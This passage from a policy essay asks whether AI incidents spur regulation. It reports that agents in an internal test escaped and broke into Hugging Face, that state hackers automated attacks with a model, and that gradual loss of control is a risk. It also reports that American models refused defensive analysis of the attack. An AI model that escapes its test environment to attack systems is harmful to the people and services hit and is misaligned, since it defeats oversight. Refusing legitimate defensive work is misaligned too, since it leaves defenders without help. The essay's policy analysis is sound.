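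A stronger trigger for regulation would be an incident like the Colonial Pipeline attack, but with an AI agent as the intruder. A service that people use would stop working, and investigators would identify the model from logs within days. The developer would need to be American and identifiable. If a foreign intelligence service had directed the agent, the public would probably be angry at that government instead, as it was after SolarWinds.

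A more harmful event is not necessarily a better warning shot. A pandemic started with AI's help would be worse than any cyberattack, but investigators might never prove where the pathogen came from, let alone that a chatbot helped design it. The chatbot developer's records might settle the matter, if the developer had kept them and was willing to share them. Governments might then respond by spending more on AI for vaccines.

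A single dramatic event may not be necessary either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who spoke to Kahn and Forlini, doubted that the Hugging Face break-in alone would lead to regulation. He thought it mattered because it came a few months after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how many security holes an AI model could find. His view is close to Baumgartner and Jones's theory that neglected warnings build up until policy shifts all at once.

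#### Companies shape the response

The White House accord already follows this path, since the developers choose their own auditors and face no penalty. It could become stricter. Kahn and Forlini cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body, with membership voluntary at first and compulsory once the safety tests had proved reliable.

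An industry body can succeed, as the electricity industry's security standards show, but those standards have the force of law and a federal commission oversees them. Standards from an AI body without legal force or federal oversight would resemble the telecom carriers' voluntary improvements after Salt Typhoon.

A weak federal reporting law could do more damage if it preempted California's and New York's. The scope of a rule matters as much. Most AI laws and proposals at the time of the break-in applied to models that a company had released, as Klonick points out, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. Lobbyists could spare developers the costliest duties just by keeping the word "released" in the definition.

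Money for defence can also take the place of limits on developers. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that American models had refused to analyse the attack because the request looked like hacking, so his company used a Chinese open model instead. He concluded that defenders need models with fewer restrictions. He has a point, and helping defenders is worthwhile, but measures that do so place no duty on the developer whose agents got out, and they are much easier to pass than limits on developers.

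Business groups have already cited AI to support an older request. They told Congress in November that AI threats made it urgent to renew the voluntary 2015 information-sharing law (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

#### The window closes

In the breach record, rules fail most often because of delay. The accord's deadlines run to the end of January and the White House task force reports in mid-February, so any legislator who would rather wait has a respectable reason to. If another subject fills the news in the spring, the bills may never reach the floor.

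A change of government ended the software attestations and the ruling on telephone networks, but a new president in 2029 could as easily strengthen AI policy as weaken it. The accord and the June executive order would be the easiest measures to cancel.

Habituation is harder to measure. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists incidents that drew little response before July. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several attacks. The main result in Washington was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December and February an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described what it believed was the first ransomware operation that AI ran from start to finish.

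The July break-in drew more attention than these incidents did, which suggests that people had not simply got used to AI incidents. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoned OpenAI's chief executive to a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general ordered the company to preserve its records. The essay suggests that the July incident drew attention because OpenAI itself stressed its importance, while the news about Mexico came from little-known security firms. The July incident also made a good story. This is one writer's reading of a handful of cases, but it implies that developers have a good deal of control over which warnings the public hears.

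### Whether to wait for a warning shot

Much of the AI governance community has put some hope in a warning shot. Following Kingdon's reasoning, those who plan for one want advocates to have drafts, allies and a public explanation ready beforehand. Because the first account of an event tends to stick, they want people to understand an accident as a general danger of AI, not as one company's mistake. Most add that nobody should try to cause a warning shot or rely on one.

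Others think this approach is a mistake, particularly people who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In their view, a suitable event may never come, or may come too late to act. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments did surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. A warning can also push policy the wrong way. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States spent heavily on science rather than slowing the space race, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

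A government that waits for dramatic harm from AI before acting could also be too late to regain control. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argue that people are likely to lose control of AI gradually, while a system appears normal most of the time. They propose five severity levels to tell policymakers when to intervene. The important threshold is between levels three and four, because beyond it the problem may be irreversible.

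The quickest responses to breaches all started from existing text, which supports the planners, but seven of the nine breaches have produced no lasting federal duty on companies, which supports their critics. A crisis is not always necessary either, since the European Union passed its main cybersecurity laws on a planned schedule.

The breach record is least helpful on a halt to AI development, the proposal some critics most want. None of the nine breaches led officials to stop companies from developing a whole class of product, and the quickest measures were the cheapest. The 35 per cent estimate applies to duties such as incident reports, audits and security standards. The odds that a single incident leads to a lasting halt are surely much lower, although this record would be a poor guide to a disaster far larger than any breach.

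The two camps disagree more about timing than about what to prepare. Much of the work, such as drafting a law, is useful whether Congress acts after an accident or in an ordinary year. To avoid delays like CIRCIA's, the statute should set the main duty and its starting date, leave only the details to an agency, and include default rules that apply if the agency is late. It should also cover models used internally and require reports of intrusions by AI agents even when nobody has confirmed any harm.

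Drafting in advance would also partly answer Klonick's strongest objection to acting quickly, that rules are hard to replace once companies have adapted to them. Klonick's example is the cookie notice, which remains on websites although few people think it works. A law written in calm conditions can still be bad, but legislators at least have time to examine what went wrong in earlier incidents. Scheduled reviews, like those in the EU's network-security directives, would be safer than a sunset clause, because a single committee chairman can block a renewal.

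The government also needs civilian experts on AI. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Leicht and Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, called a major AI bill in 2026 unlikely and urged the administration to strengthen CAISI, the centre that tests AI models, without waiting for Congress. They fear that an unprepared government will either overreact or have no options left. Without civilian expertise, intelligence agencies would probably take over and make decisions in secret. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, and defences against engineered diseases also take years to build.

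In May 2021, TSA's emergency powers let it act despite its tiny pipeline staff, but it then had to rewrite its hurried second directive. This suggests that an AI regulator would need both the power to act within weeks and enough engineers to get its orders right.

Someone other than the developer should also be able to establish what happened in an incident. In July the public depended on OpenAI's account of its own failure until outside investigators published theirs. Congress could create a board with the power to demand documents and have it investigate every serious incident, including those that companies don't publicise. Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board is the obvious model.
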